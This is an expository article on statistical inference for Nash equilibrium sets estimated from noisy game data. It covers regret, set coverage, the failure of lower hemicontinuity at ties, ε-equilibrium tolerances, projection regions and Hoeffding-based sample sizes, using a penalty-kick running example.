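# Statistical inference for Nash equilibrium sets estimated from game data

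## Games, estimated payoffs and the meaning of coverage

A game is a model of a situation in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Finding the equilibria requires the players' payoffs, which in applied work are usually estimated from data, such as win rates in a tournament, average profits over many runs of a simulation, or the past behaviour of firms. These estimates contain error, so the equilibria computed from them do too. Statistical inference for Nash equilibrium sets is used to estimate the size of that error and to construct from the data a region that contains the true equilibria with a stated probability.

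### Games, deviation gains and regret

A finite normal-form game has a finite set of players, a finite list $S_i$ of pure strategies for each player $i$, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player that assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. A mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ is a probability distribution over $S_i$. A strategy profile $\sigma$ assigns each player a strategy, possibly mixed, and $\sigma_{-i}$ denotes the strategies of everyone except $i$. The players randomise independently, so the payoff from a mixed profile is an expected value. The letter $u$ without a subscript denotes all the game's payoffs together.

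Suppose player $i$ abandons the profile $\sigma$ for a pure strategy $s$ while the others stay put. The deviation gain is

$$u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma),$$

and the regret of the profile is the largest such gain open to any player:

$$r(\sigma;u) = \max_i \max_{s \in S_i} \left[\, u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \,\right].$$

Regret is never negative. A mixed strategy earns an average of what its pure strategies earn, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when its regret is zero, and an ε-equilibrium when its regret is at most ε. The corresponding sets are

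$$E(u) = \{\sigma : r(\sigma;u) = 0\}, \qquad E_\varepsilon(u) = \{\sigma : r(\sigma;u) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The definitions match those in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of games built from simulation data. Computer scientists call these games empirical games.

Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but many have more. In "Bach or Stravinsky", an example from the survey, two people each pick a concert. Each gets 3 if they meet at their own favourite, 2 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they end up apart. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 0.6. Equilibria can also form a continuum. If two of a player's strategies give everybody the same payoffs whatever the others do, any mixture of the two can replace either one,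 and a single equilibrium becomes a whole segment. This is why the object of inference is the set $E(u)$. When a researcher reports one computed equilibrium with an error bar, the algorithm has already selected it from among the equilibria, often without the researcher noticing.

### A penalty kick

A small game with one equilibrium will serve as the running example. A kicker and a goalkeeper choose left or right at the same moment. The entries are the kicker's chances of scoring:

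| | Keeper left | Keeper right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker left | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Kicker right | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The kicker wants the scoring chance high and the keeper wants it low, so one table describes both players' payoffs. The rates come from *Professionals play minimax* (2003), in which Palacios-Huerta tested equilibrium theory on penalties from professional matches, using a data set of 1,417 kicks from 1995 to 2000. "Left" there means the kicker's less natural side. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham round the rates to the four numbers above in *Data*, a set of lecture slides. The running example is only illustrative and uses invented sample sizes, with each rate treated as the share of goals in 200 kicks.

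In each row and each column the kicker scores less often when the keeper guesses the side correctly. No pair of pure strategies is then stable, and the only equilibrium is mixed. Let $q$ be the probability that the keeper goes left. The kicker will mix only if both sides score equally often:

$$0.58q + 0.95(1-q) = 0.93q + 0.70(1-q).$$

This gives $0.25(1-q) = 0.35q$, so $q = 5/12$, or 0.417. Let $p$ be the probability that the kicker goes left. The keeper mixes only if

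$$0.58p + 0.93(1-p) = 0.95p + 0.70(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 23/60$, or 0.383. Putting $q$ back into either side of the kicker's equation yields the value of the game, the scoring chance in equilibrium, which is 0.796. Each player's probability depends on the condition that makes the *other* player indifferent, a feature of mixed equilibria that matters a good deal once the rates are uncertain.

If both players toss a fair coin, the kicker scores with probability 0.79. The kicker could raise this to 0.815 by always kicking right, a gain of 0.025. The keeper could instead lower it from 0.79 to 0.755 by always diving left, a gain of 0.035. The regret of the coin-tossing profile is the larger gain, 0.035, so the profile is close to equilibrium in payoffs even though its probabilities are some distance from the equilibrium ones.

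All three numbers in the solution are estimates with standard errors, since another 800 kicks would give different rates. Rounding the rates also changes the solution slightly. From the unrounded rates (58.30, 94.97, 92.91 and 69.92%), Palacios-Huerta gets 0.385 for the kicker and 0.420 for the keeper.

### Measured payoffs and observed play

Sometimes the researcher can measure payoffs directly, with noise. A simulator plays out a strategy profile many times, or a tournament repeatedly pits the same strategies against each other, and the researcher averages the results to estimate each payoff. This gives an estimated game, with payoffs $\hat u$ in place of $u$. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, describe this as the most common way to build a game from simulation data. They also note that an exact equilibrium of the estimated game may have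 non-negligible regret in the true one.

Precise payoff estimates can still leave the equilibrium uncertain, as tournament records for a trading card game show. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) treats the choice of deck as the strategy and the win rate of one deck against another as the payoff. The 95% interval for a win rate is about ±1.8 percentage points for a pairing with 2,845 recorded games and about ±9 points for one with around 100. The study redrew every win rate from its interval 10,000 times and solved the game each time. Only 2.1% of the redraws gave an equilibrium with exactly the same decks as the original. However, three decks each appeared in more than 96% of the redrawn equilibria, and the most popular deck had zero weight in 77.9%. These percentages measure sensitivity and are not confidence levels, because the exercise gives no guarantee about the true game. They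 do suggest that some statements about an equilibrium set can be nearly certain while others drawn from the same data are very unreliable.

With measured payoffs, unlimited observations would in principle reveal $u$, which completely determines $E(u)$. There may still be several equilibria, but only because the game itself has several. However, "true game" here means the game that generates the data. Wellman and colleagues point out that a simulator only approximates the situation of interest and that an empirical game usually includes only some of the possible strategies. Confidence regions account for sampling noise but not for either of these errors.

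In other applications, the researcher observes the players' actions but not their payoffs. Economists who study which firms enter which markets are typically in this position. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version in which two players repeatedly play one fixed equilibrium of an unknown game and an observer records their actions. The observer can learn how often each action occurs, but no amount of data identifies the payoff matrix, because many matrices make the same behaviour an equilibrium. For example, if all payoffs are zero, any behaviour is an equilibrium.

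Suppose a record of penalty kicks lists the sides chosen but not the goals, and is long enough to give the frequencies 0.383 and 0.417 exactly. If this is equilibrium play, the kicker's indifference gives one linear equation in the four scoring rates and the keeper's gives another, but two equations cannot determine four numbers. Multiplying all four true rates by one constant and adding a second constant produces a table that fits just as well, provided its entries remain between 0 and 1. The multiplier can even be negative. For example, replacing each rate by its complement gives 0.42 and 0.05 in the top row and 0.07 and 0.30 in the bottom one. The same mixing is still an equilibrium, although the kicker now scores more often when the keeper guesses correctly. The frequencies alone therefore do not determine whether the keeper benefits from guessing correctly.

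The identified set is the set of all parameter values consistent with the model and the population distribution of the data. Kline, Pakes and Tamer (2021), in *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization*, describe it as reflecting what an econometrician can learn from the data and the assumptions. Extra assumptions shrink the set, such as restricting payoffs to a small parametric family or, in models of firms, imposing inequalities implied by sensible play. If only one point remains, the parameter is identified in the ordinary sense. Otherwise it is only partially identified, and a larger sample does not shrink the set further.

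Both settings thus involve sets, but for different reasons. When payoffs are measured, the set consists of equilibria, because the game has several. Observed play instead leads to a set of payoff values that fit the data equally well. The two settings share most of their statistical vocabulary, which econometricians largely developed for identified sets.

### Covering each equilibrium or all of them

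A confidence region $C_n$ is a set computed from a sample of size $n$ by a rule fixed in advance. It has level $1-\alpha$ if it contains its target with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over repeated samples. When the target is a set, "contains its target" can mean two things.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, drew the distinction for a single number known only to lie between two bounds, both estimated from data. Earlier work had built intervals that cover the entire range between the bounds. Imbens and Manski proposed intervals that cover the true value, wherever it lies in the range. This requirement is weaker, because an interval that covers the whole range also covers the true value, and it permits shorter intervals. If the range is wide, the true value can be near one end at most, so only an error at that end can make the interval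 miss it. In their leading example, a mean with some data missing, 95% coverage of the true value therefore needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors at each end, compared with 1.96 for the whole range.

Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, bring the distinction to the payoff parameters of games. It carries over to the equilibria themselves once $E(u)$ takes the place of the range. Coverage of each equilibrium means

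$$P(\sigma \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in E(u),$$

and coverage of the whole set means

$$P(E(u) \subseteq C_n) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The two kinds of coverage coincide in the penalty game, which has only one equilibrium, but can differ in Bach or Stravinsky, which has three. A region could contain each of the three with probability 0.95 and still miss at least one of them 15% of the time, if the misses never occur together. Raising the coverage of each equilibrium to about 98.3% would guarantee 95% coverage of all three, but this correction requires a finite number of equilibria, so it does not work for a continuum.

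The gap can be substantial in simulations. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) reports simulation designs in which regions known to be valid for the parameter cover the entire identified set less often than their nominal level. A cruder method, which takes percentiles as though the parameter were identified, covered the set about 66% of the time instead of the nominal 90%.

The right kind of coverage depends on the claim. Imbens and Manski's case for the weaker kind, coverage of each point, rests on there being one true value, even if the data cannot identify it. The same reasoning applies to a game when the players are at one equilibrium and the question is which one. Coverage of each equilibrium is then enough, as long as the equilibrium they play does not depend on the noise in the sample. But many claims concern all equilibria at once, such as that no equilibrium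 uses a given deck, or that every equilibrium keeps the scoring rate below 0.85. These claims need coverage of the whole set. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, warns that the truth is sometimes itself a set, as when survey respondents' beliefs really are intervals, and that only whole-set coverage then makes sense. This seems the more natural reading for a game with measured payoffs, since the payoffs determine $E(u)$ but do not single out one member as the true one.

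Coverage alone does not make a region useful. The set of all strategy profiles covers everything with certainty. A common measure of how well one set approximates another is the Hausdorff distance,

$$d_H(A,B) = \max\left\{ \sup_{a\in A}\inf_{b\in B} d(a,b),\ \sup_{b\in B}\inf_{a\in A} d(a,b) \right\},$$

the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. It penalises omissions as well as additions. Take an estimate of the equilibria in Bach or Stravinsky that lists the two pure ones correctly and leaves out the mixed one. Everything on the list is exactly right. If distance means the largest difference in any single probability, however, the missing equilibrium lies 0.6 from the nearest listed one, and so the Hausdorff distance is 0.6.

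### Pointwise and uniform validity

Some regions have their stated coverage at every sample size. Many others have it only asymptotically, meaning in the limit as $n$ grows, and asymptotic validity comes in a weak and a strong form. Pointwise validity fixes the distribution $P$ of the data first and then lets $n$ grow. Uniform validity takes the worst distribution at each $n$ and requires that even this worst coverage approach the stated level. For coverage of each equilibrium the uniform requirement reads

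$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{P}\ \inf_{\sigma \in E(u_P)} P(\sigma \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $u_P$ denotes the true payoffs under $P$. For the whole set, the event $E(u_P) \subseteq C_n$ replaces $\sigma \in C_n$ and the inner infimum disappears.

This matters here, although in many ordinary problems it is only a technicality. Canay and Shaikh (2016) show why with a simple example in *Practical and Theoretical Advances in Inference for Partially Identified Models*. A parameter lies between two unknown means, each estimated by a sample average of observations with variance 1. Following the one-sided logic just described, the region runs from $1.645/\sqrt{n}$ below the lower average to $1.645/\sqrt{n}$ above the upper one. For any fixed gap between the means, coverage tends to at least 95% as $n$ grows. But at every $n$ there are gaps so small that the region can miss on either side,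 and coverage falls towards 90%. By their formula, with 100 observations and a gap of 0.01, coverage at either end of the range is about 91%. With 10,000 observations, coverage is almost 95% for that gap but about 91% for a gap of 0.001, so a user who does not know the gap cannot tell whether the sample is large enough.

Imbens and Manski noticed the same defect in their own simplest interval. It had the absurd consequence that, with almost no data missing, the interval was shorter than the standard one for complete data. They corrected it by increasing the margin from 1.645 towards 1.96 standard errors as the estimated gap approaches zero. Stoye (2009), in *More on confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, found that their general result for the corrected interval implicitly requires a superefficient estimate of a nuisance parameter, the gap. Such an estimate is unusually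 accurate when the true gap is near zero.

In a game, a near tie between strategies corresponds to a tiny gap. An equilibrium can exclude a strategy because switching to it would lower the player's payoff, but at any sample size there are games in which that loss is smaller than the sampling error.

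## Why small payoff errors can change the equilibrium set

As the sample grows, the estimated payoffs approach the true ones, and the equilibria of the estimated game end up close to true equilibria. But a true equilibrium may have no counterpart in the estimated game, however large the sample, so the estimated equilibrium set may not approach the true set.

### Upper and lower hemicontinuity

The map $E$ assigns a set of equilibria to each list of payoffs. Continuity of a set-valued map consists of two properties, upper and lower hemicontinuity. Let payoffs $u_n$ converge to $u$. In a finite game, upper hemicontinuity means that if $\sigma_n \in E(u_n)$ for every $n$ and $\sigma_n \to \sigma$, then $\sigma \in E(u)$. Lower hemicontinuity means that every equilibrium in $E(u)$ is the limit of some sequence of equilibria $\sigma_n \in E(u_n)$. If upper hemicontinuity failed, the estimated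 game could have equilibria far from any true equilibrium, even with very small payoff errors. When lower hemicontinuity fails, such errors can leave the estimated game with no equilibrium near one of the true equilibria.

Upper hemicontinuity always holds in finite games, and the proof is short. Each deviation gain is a polynomial in the payoffs and the probabilities, and regret is the largest of finitely many deviation gains, so $r(\sigma;u)$ is continuous in both arguments together. Therefore

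$$r(\sigma;u) = \lim_{n\to\infty} r(\sigma_n;u_n) = 0,$$

and $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of $u$. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) extends the property to every game with bounded payoffs, including games with infinitely many strategies, under a broader definition of a mixed strategy.

The converse does not hold, since an equilibrium $\sigma$ of $u$ may not be close to any equilibrium of a nearby game. Continuity keeps the regret of $\sigma$ small in the nearby game, but an equilibrium requires zero regret. A tiny change in payoffs can make regret slightly positive at $\sigma$ and at every profile near it.

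### A choice between U and D

The simplest example has one player, who chooses U or D. Let $\delta$ be the payoff from U minus the payoff from D, and let $p$ be the probability of choosing U. The only equilibrium is $p = 1$ if $\delta > 0$ and $p = 0$ if $\delta < 0$. If $\delta = 0$, the player is indifferent, so every $p$ from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium.

Suppose the true value of $\delta$ is 0 and the researcher estimates it by a sample average $\hat\delta$. With continuous noise, $\hat\delta$ is almost never exactly zero, so the estimated equilibrium set is either $\{0\}$ or $\{1\}$, while the true set is $[0,1]$. The Hausdorff distance between them is 1 however large the sample, because one end of the interval is always at distance 1 from the estimate. The estimated set also keeps switching between $\{0\}$ and $\{1\}$ as data arrive, because an average of observations with mean zero changes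 sign repeatedly. Win-or-lose data allow exact ties, but these become rarer with more data. If two options each win half the time, their win rates tie with probability about 0.056 after 100 trials of each and about 0.006 after 10,000.

An equilibrium can also vanish when it is isolated. Suppose one player chooses Top or Bottom and another chooses Left or Right. Each receives 1 if they choose Top and Left, and 0 otherwise. Top and Left is an equilibrium. Bottom and Right is also an equilibrium, but both players are indifferent about switching, because a player who switches alone still receives 0. If the estimated payoffs make switching look slightly profitable for either player, switching becomes better for that player whatever the other does, and the second equilibrium disappears. With independent, symmetric errors in the two players' payoffs, it survives in only a quarter of samples, at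 every sample size. *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* (2009) contains a similar case, in which a small perturbation of the payoffs eliminates all equilibria but one.

The problem can arise even without ties between listed strategies. Feinstein (2020), in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games*, gives an example in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The second player's best reply is to match the first, and the first player's best reply is $x$ times the second player's number, capped at 1. When $x < 1$, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. When $x > 1$, both choosing 1 is also an equilibrium. At $x = 1$, every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. If the true $x$ is 1, any error in estimating it eliminates every equilibrium strictly between 0 and 1. Feinstein is concerned with parameters calibrated from data, such as the players'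 risk aversion, where such errors lead to an undercount of the true equilibria.

Game theorists sometimes choose among equilibria by perturbing the game and keeping those that survive, but this is a weak reason to discard equilibria that disappear because of estimation error. In an estimated game, the perturbation is the researcher's measurement error, which the players never face. If someone who is truly indifferent between U and D chooses each half the time, a finding that D is never played is wrong. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, also weaken the case for such selection in general. They prove that for any equilibrium and any sequence of perturbations, some sequence of ε-equilibria of the perturbed games converges to it, so the selection depends on players optimising exactly.

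### Vorobeychik's convergence results

The standard large-sample theory for simulated games is compatible with all these failures. Vorobeychik's *Probabilistic analysis of simulation-based games* studied the asymptotics of equilibria computed from simulation data. For finite games, the slides *Strategic Analysis with Simulation-Based Games* (2011) state as theorems that estimated regret converges to true regret almost surely and uniformly over all mixed profiles, and that the estimated equilibria converge to a subset of the true equilibria.

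The first theorem has a simple explanation. Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest error in any entry of the estimated payoffs $\hat u_n$. A deviation gain is the difference between two expected payoffs, and each of these is off by at most $\Delta_n$. Hence, for every profile at once,

$$|\,r(\sigma;\hat u_n) - r(\sigma;u)\,| \le 2\Delta_n.$$

A finite game has finitely many payoff entries, so $\Delta_n$ converges to zero by the law of large numbers. The second theorem then follows from applying upper hemicontinuity to the random payoffs.

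The second theorem allows the estimated set to be only a subset of the true equilibria. Both theorems hold in the U-or-D game, since estimated regret converges everywhere and the estimated equilibrium is always a true one. But the estimate omits all the other equilibria, and the one it reports can change with the next batch of data. The theorems also don't give the number of simulations needed or the probability that the computed set contains a particular equilibrium.

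Vorobeychik's other consistency results concern single profiles. One is for an estimator that selects the most probable equilibrium given the data. This estimator is almost surely unique, so it returns one profile even when the game has several equilibria. For games with infinitely many strategies, Vorobeychik proposes searching for the profile with the lowest estimated regret. If an equilibrium exists, the true regret of that profile converges in probability to zero. These results are useful for finding one good profile, but they do not describe the rest of the equilibrium set.

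### Keeping near-equilibria

The problem comes from requiring a regret of exactly zero, so the researcher relaxes that requirement. Instead of $E(\hat u_n)$, the researcher reports $E_{\varepsilon_n}(\hat u_n)$, the set of profiles whose estimated regret is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon_n$. The tolerance must go to zero ($\varepsilon_n \to 0$) so that false equilibria drop out, but more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$ ($\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_n \to \infty$) so that it eventually exceeds the sampling error.

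The proof that this works rests on an inclusion that Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data*, establish for any two games whose payoffs are close. If payoff observations have finite variance, $\Delta_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the event $2\Delta_n \le \varepsilon_n$ has probability tending to one. Suppose it occurs. A true equilibrium has true regret zero, so its estimated regret is at most $2\Delta_n \le \varepsilon_n$, and the reported set contains it. A profile in the reported set has estimated regret of at most $\varepsilon_n$, so its true regret is at most $\varepsilon_n + 2\Delta_n \le 2\varepsilon_n$. Together,

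$$E(u) \subseteq E_{\varepsilon_n}(\hat u_n) \subseteq E_{2\varepsilon_n}(u).$$

The left-hand inclusion means that no equilibrium is missing. It remains to show that the right-hand set shrinks to $E(u)$. If it did not, there would be profiles $\sigma_k$ whose true regret tends to zero but which all stay at least some distance $d > 0$ from every equilibrium. The set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded, so a subsequence of them converges to some profile $\sigma$. By continuity $\sigma$ has regret zero, which makes it an equilibrium, although it lies at least $d$ from every equilibrium. This is a contradiction, so

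$$d_H\big(E_{\varepsilon_n}(\hat u_n),\,E(u)\big) \to 0 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

In *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Levine (1986) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria to arise as limits of ε-equilibria of games with smaller strategy spaces. Feinstein proves, for a wide class of games, that approximate equilibria recover the full equilibrium set. But in that theorem the parameters converge at a fixed tolerance before the tolerance shrinks. A researcher with one sample needs a single tolerance, so the rate condition on $\varepsilon_n$ is essential.

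A fixed tolerance instead changes the target to the set of true ε-equilibria, which can also be discontinuous. *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) proves that this set is both upper and lower hemicontinuous in two-player zero-sum games. In those games the set is convex, and moving slightly from any member towards an exact equilibrium brings regret below ε. This argument fails in general-sum games because regret may rise along the way. For example, if the payoffs in the Top-and-Left game are changed so that each player would gain exactly 0.1 by switching from Bottom and Right, that profile becomes an isolated member of $E_{0.1}(u)$, and a slight further increase in the gains removes it. The shrinking tolerance avoids this problem because it only has to retain exact equilibria, whose true regret is zero, which leaves room for error in the estimated payoffs.

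Consistency guarantees only that the probability of missing an equilibrium goes to zero as the sample grows. It doesn't bound that probability at a given sample size, so the reported set has no coverage level. If $\varepsilon_n$ satisfies the rate condition, so does $\varepsilon_n/100$, but the two can give very different results. In the U-or-D game with $\delta = 0$, a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$ and $n = 100$, the tolerance $n^{-1/4}$ retains the whole interval with probability above 0.99, while $n^{-1/4}/100$ retains it with probability of about 0.025.

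A large tolerance can leave many strategies in the reported set that are not equilibria. Suppose that U is better by $\delta = 0.2$, so that $p = 1$ is the only equilibrium, and that the estimate is accurate. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon_n = n^{-1/4}$, the reported set includes every $p$ at $n = 100$ and every $p \ge 0.5$ at $n = 10{,}000$. Narrowing it to $p \ge 0.95$ takes a hundred million observations.

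### Regular games

Most games do not have exact ties, and in these even the unadjusted estimate $E(\hat u_n)$ is consistent. The relevant condition is regularity, which *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) defines by two requirements. First, every unused strategy must earn strictly less than the strategies in use. Second, the matrix of derivatives of the indifference conditions for the strategies in use must be invertible, so that, by the implicit function theorem, these conditions determine probabilities that vary smoothly with payoffs. In the U-or-D game at $\delta = 0$, the pure equilibria fail the first requirement because the unused choice earns just as much. The mixed equilibria fail the second because the player is indifferent at every $p$, so the indifference condition does not determine $p$.

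The equilibrium of the penalty game is regular, so a small payoff error moves it only slightly. If the scoring rate for a left kick with the keeper going left rises from 0.58 to 0.59, the kicker's probability of going left moves from 0.383 to 0.390 and the keeper's from 0.417 to 0.424.

Regularity is also the normal case. Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*, proved that finite games have a finite and odd number of equilibria, except on a closed set of measure zero. The Top-and-Left game is an exception because it has two equilibria. Its estimated versions have either one or three, since a mixed equilibrium appears close to Bottom and Right whenever that profile remains an equilibrium. Van Damme (1981), in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form*, showed that regular equilibria are essential, meaning that every nearby game has an equilibrium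 close to them. In almost all games, then, every equilibrium is essential and lower hemicontinuity holds. Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, extended these properties to games played over many periods. They consider this especially useful for researchers who estimate a game's primitives with error, since slight changes in the primitives do not severely alter the players' interaction.

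This reassurance holds for each regular game separately, once the errors are small enough for that game. How small they must be depends on the distance to the nearest irregular game. Irregular games lie on the boundaries between regions of payoffs with different equilibria. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) notes that lower hemicontinuity fails at these boundaries. The boundaries have zero volume, but regular games lie arbitrarily close to them on both sides.

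Suppose that guessing correctly hardly helps the goalkeeper: the kicker scores with probability 0.79 when the keeper picks the right side and 0.80 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, which is regular, both players choose each side with probability 1/2. Now suppose the estimated scoring rate is too high when both go left, while the other three rates are exactly right. If the estimate is 0.795, the keeper's estimated probability of going left is 2/3 instead of 1/2. At 0.80, the kicker always goes left and any behaviour by the keeper is an equilibrium. At 0.805, the kicker still always goes left, and the keeper always goes right. With 200 kicks behind each rate, the standard error is almost 0.03, well above the errors of 0.005 to 0.015 that produce these changes. The data would still show fairly clearly that the choice of side matters little for scoring.

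Some games are irregular because the structure of the application forces ties between payoffs. For example, two trading programs that differ only in situations that never arise have equal true payoffs, but separate simulation runs will give them different estimates. Harsanyi's theorem shows that almost all games of a given size are regular, but it doesn't rule out these exceptions.

A better estimator cannot remove the difficulty either. Consider two versions of the U-or-D game with normally distributed noise and a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$, one with $\delta = 0$ and one with $\delta = 0.1/\sqrt n$. The second game is regular, but the sign of $\hat\delta$ is wrong 46% of the time. The data from the two games are also so similar that no event differs in probability between them by more than about 0.04. Their equilibrium sets, $[0,1]$ and $\{1\}$, are at distance 1, so no estimate can be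 less than 1/2 from both. For any estimator, therefore, the probability of coming that close to the true set is at most about 0.52 in at least one of the two games. This holds at every sample size because $\delta$ in the second game shrinks in proportion to the standard error. The limit does not apply to a region that is allowed to be larger than the equilibrium set, because $[0,1]$ contains the equilibria of both games.

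## Sets that contain every equilibrium in finite samples

A region larger than the equilibrium set can have its stated coverage at every sample size, even in games with ties. The simplest way to build one is to take a confidence region for the payoffs and collect every equilibrium of every game whose payoffs lie in it.

### From a payoff region to equilibria

Let $\mathcal U_n$ be a set of possible payoff lists, computed from the data, that contains the true payoffs $u$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It could consist of one interval for each payoff, wide enough that all the intervals hold at once. Now take the equilibria of every game in this set:

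$$C_n = \bigcup_{v\in\mathcal U_n} E(v).$$

Whenever $\mathcal U_n$ contains $u$, the set $E(u)$ is part of the union. Therefore

$$P(E(u)\subseteq C_n) \ge P(u\in\mathcal U_n) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Statisticians call this construction projection. It covers the whole equilibrium set, and therefore each equilibrium in it. The proof does not use continuity, so the result still holds when there are ties or continua of equilibria. If $\mathcal U_n$ has at least its nominal coverage at every sample size and for every allowed distribution of the data, so does $C_n$.

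$C_n$ is usually larger than it needs to be. Many different games have the same equilibria, so $C_n$ can contain all of $E(u)$ even when $\mathcal U_n$ misses $u$. Suppose U and D have equal payoffs in the one-player game, and the two estimated payoffs have independent normal errors with standard error $s$. Intervals of $\pm 2.24s$ cover both payoffs with probability 95%. As long as these intervals overlap, some game in $\mathcal U_n$ has a tie, and $C_n$ is the whole of $[0,1]$. The intervals fail to overlap only if the estimates differ by more than $4.47s$, which happens in about 0.16% of samples, so the actual coverage is about 99.8%. The equilibrium depends only on the difference between the payoffs, and a 95% interval for that difference would need a margin of $2.77s$ rather than $4.47s$.

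Computing $C_n$ is also difficult. For one fixed profile, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the payoffs, so a computer can check whether any game in $\mathcal U_n$ satisfies them. But there is a continuum of profiles, and those that pass may form several separate pieces with curved boundaries. Even a single game can be hard to solve, because computing mixed equilibria is PPAD-complete, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, 2019).

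In a common case, $\mathcal U_n$ allows every payoff of every player to differ from its estimate by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. A profile then belongs to $C_n$ exactly when each strategy it uses has an estimated payoff within $2\varepsilon$ of the best available. Computer scientists call such a profile a well-supported $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The bound is $2\varepsilon$ because errors of at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the payoffs of weaker strategies and lower those of stronger ones until all the strategies in use tie for best, but cannot close a gap wider than $2\varepsilon$.

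### The 2ε and 4ε inclusions

Most of the literature uses a simpler set based on regret. Suppose again that every estimated payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The estimated and true regret of any profile then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, by the same bound that explains Vorobeychik's first theorem. A true equilibrium therefore has an estimated regret of at most $2\varepsilon$, and any profile with an estimated regret of at most $2\varepsilon$ has a true regret of at most $4\varepsilon$. In symbols,

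$$E(u)\subseteq E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)\subseteq E_{4\varepsilon}(u).$$

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved the related result that an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the true one. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues proved the two inclusions above and described them as perfect recall and approximately perfect precision. Perfect recall means that $E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)$ contains every equilibrium of the true game. It may also contain spurious profiles, but by the second inclusion none of them has a true regret above $4\varepsilon$. Both inclusions hold whenever the payoff errors stay within $\varepsilon$, so they hold together with at least the probability of that event.

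The regret-based set always contains $C_n$ and can be much larger. When U is better than D by 0.2, a regret tolerance of $2\varepsilon=0.1$ keeps every $p\ge 0.5$, as before. But payoff errors could not explain a gap of 0.2, so $C_n$ contains only $p=1$. The regret-based set never excludes a strategy completely, because putting a small enough weight on even a very bad strategy adds very little regret. A researcher would need the projection to show that no equilibrium uses a given deck in a card game.

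### How many samples this takes

It remains to find an $\varepsilon$ that holds for all payoffs at once. Hoeffding's inequality provides one if the payoffs are bounded. Suppose each observation of a payoff lies in an interval of length $c$, and there are $m$ independent observations. Then their average misses the true payoff by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/c^2}$. For $N$ payoffs, the probability of at least one such miss is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, a step known as the union bound. Setting this sum equal to $\alpha$ gives

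$$\varepsilon = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\alpha)}{2m}}, \qquad m = \frac{c^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\alpha}.$$

A game with two players, ten strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1 has 100 pure profiles with two payoffs at each, so $N=200$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the formula gives $m=\ln(8000)/0.005$, which rounds up to 1,798 samples per profile, or about 180,000 simulator runs for the whole game. The reported set contains every equilibrium with probability at least 95%, but it may also contain profiles with a regret of up to 0.2. Reducing that limit to 0.05 takes 16 times as many samples, or 28,760 per profile.

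The size of the game has a much smaller effect on the number of samples per profile, because $N$ appears inside a logarithm. If each player has 100 strategies, this number rises only from 1,798 to 2,719. However, there are then 10,000 profiles to sample, so the total exceeds 27 million runs.

In the penalty game, the set with this guarantee is large. Four scoring rates determine both players' payoffs, so $N=4$, and with 200 kicks behind each rate, $\varepsilon\approx 0.113$. The tolerance $2\varepsilon$ is about 0.225, which excludes the four pure profiles, whose estimated regrets range from 0.23 to 0.37. But if one player mixes evenly, the set allows the other player any mixture. Projection gives slightly tighter bounds, limiting the kicker's probability of going left to between 0.01 and 0.76 and the keeper's to between 0.04 and 0.79. Large-sample critical values can give narrower regions,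 but their coverage is not guaranteed at 200 kicks.

Tuyls and colleagues applied a similar calculation to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. They compared three versions, with 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairs. In the estimated game, the equilibrium was for everyone to use the strongest version. They concluded that this is a 0.3-equilibrium of the true game with probability at least 0.78. This result is not very informative, because a player might still raise its win rate by up to 30 percentage points by switching to another version.

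Their calculation multiplies the probabilities for the different pairs, which requires the errors to be independent across pairs. The union bound does not require this, and on the same data it gives 0.77 instead of 0.78. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues consider the assumption needlessly strong, since a simulator may draw one random condition, such as the weather, that affects all payoffs. The observations of any one payoff must still be independent of each other.

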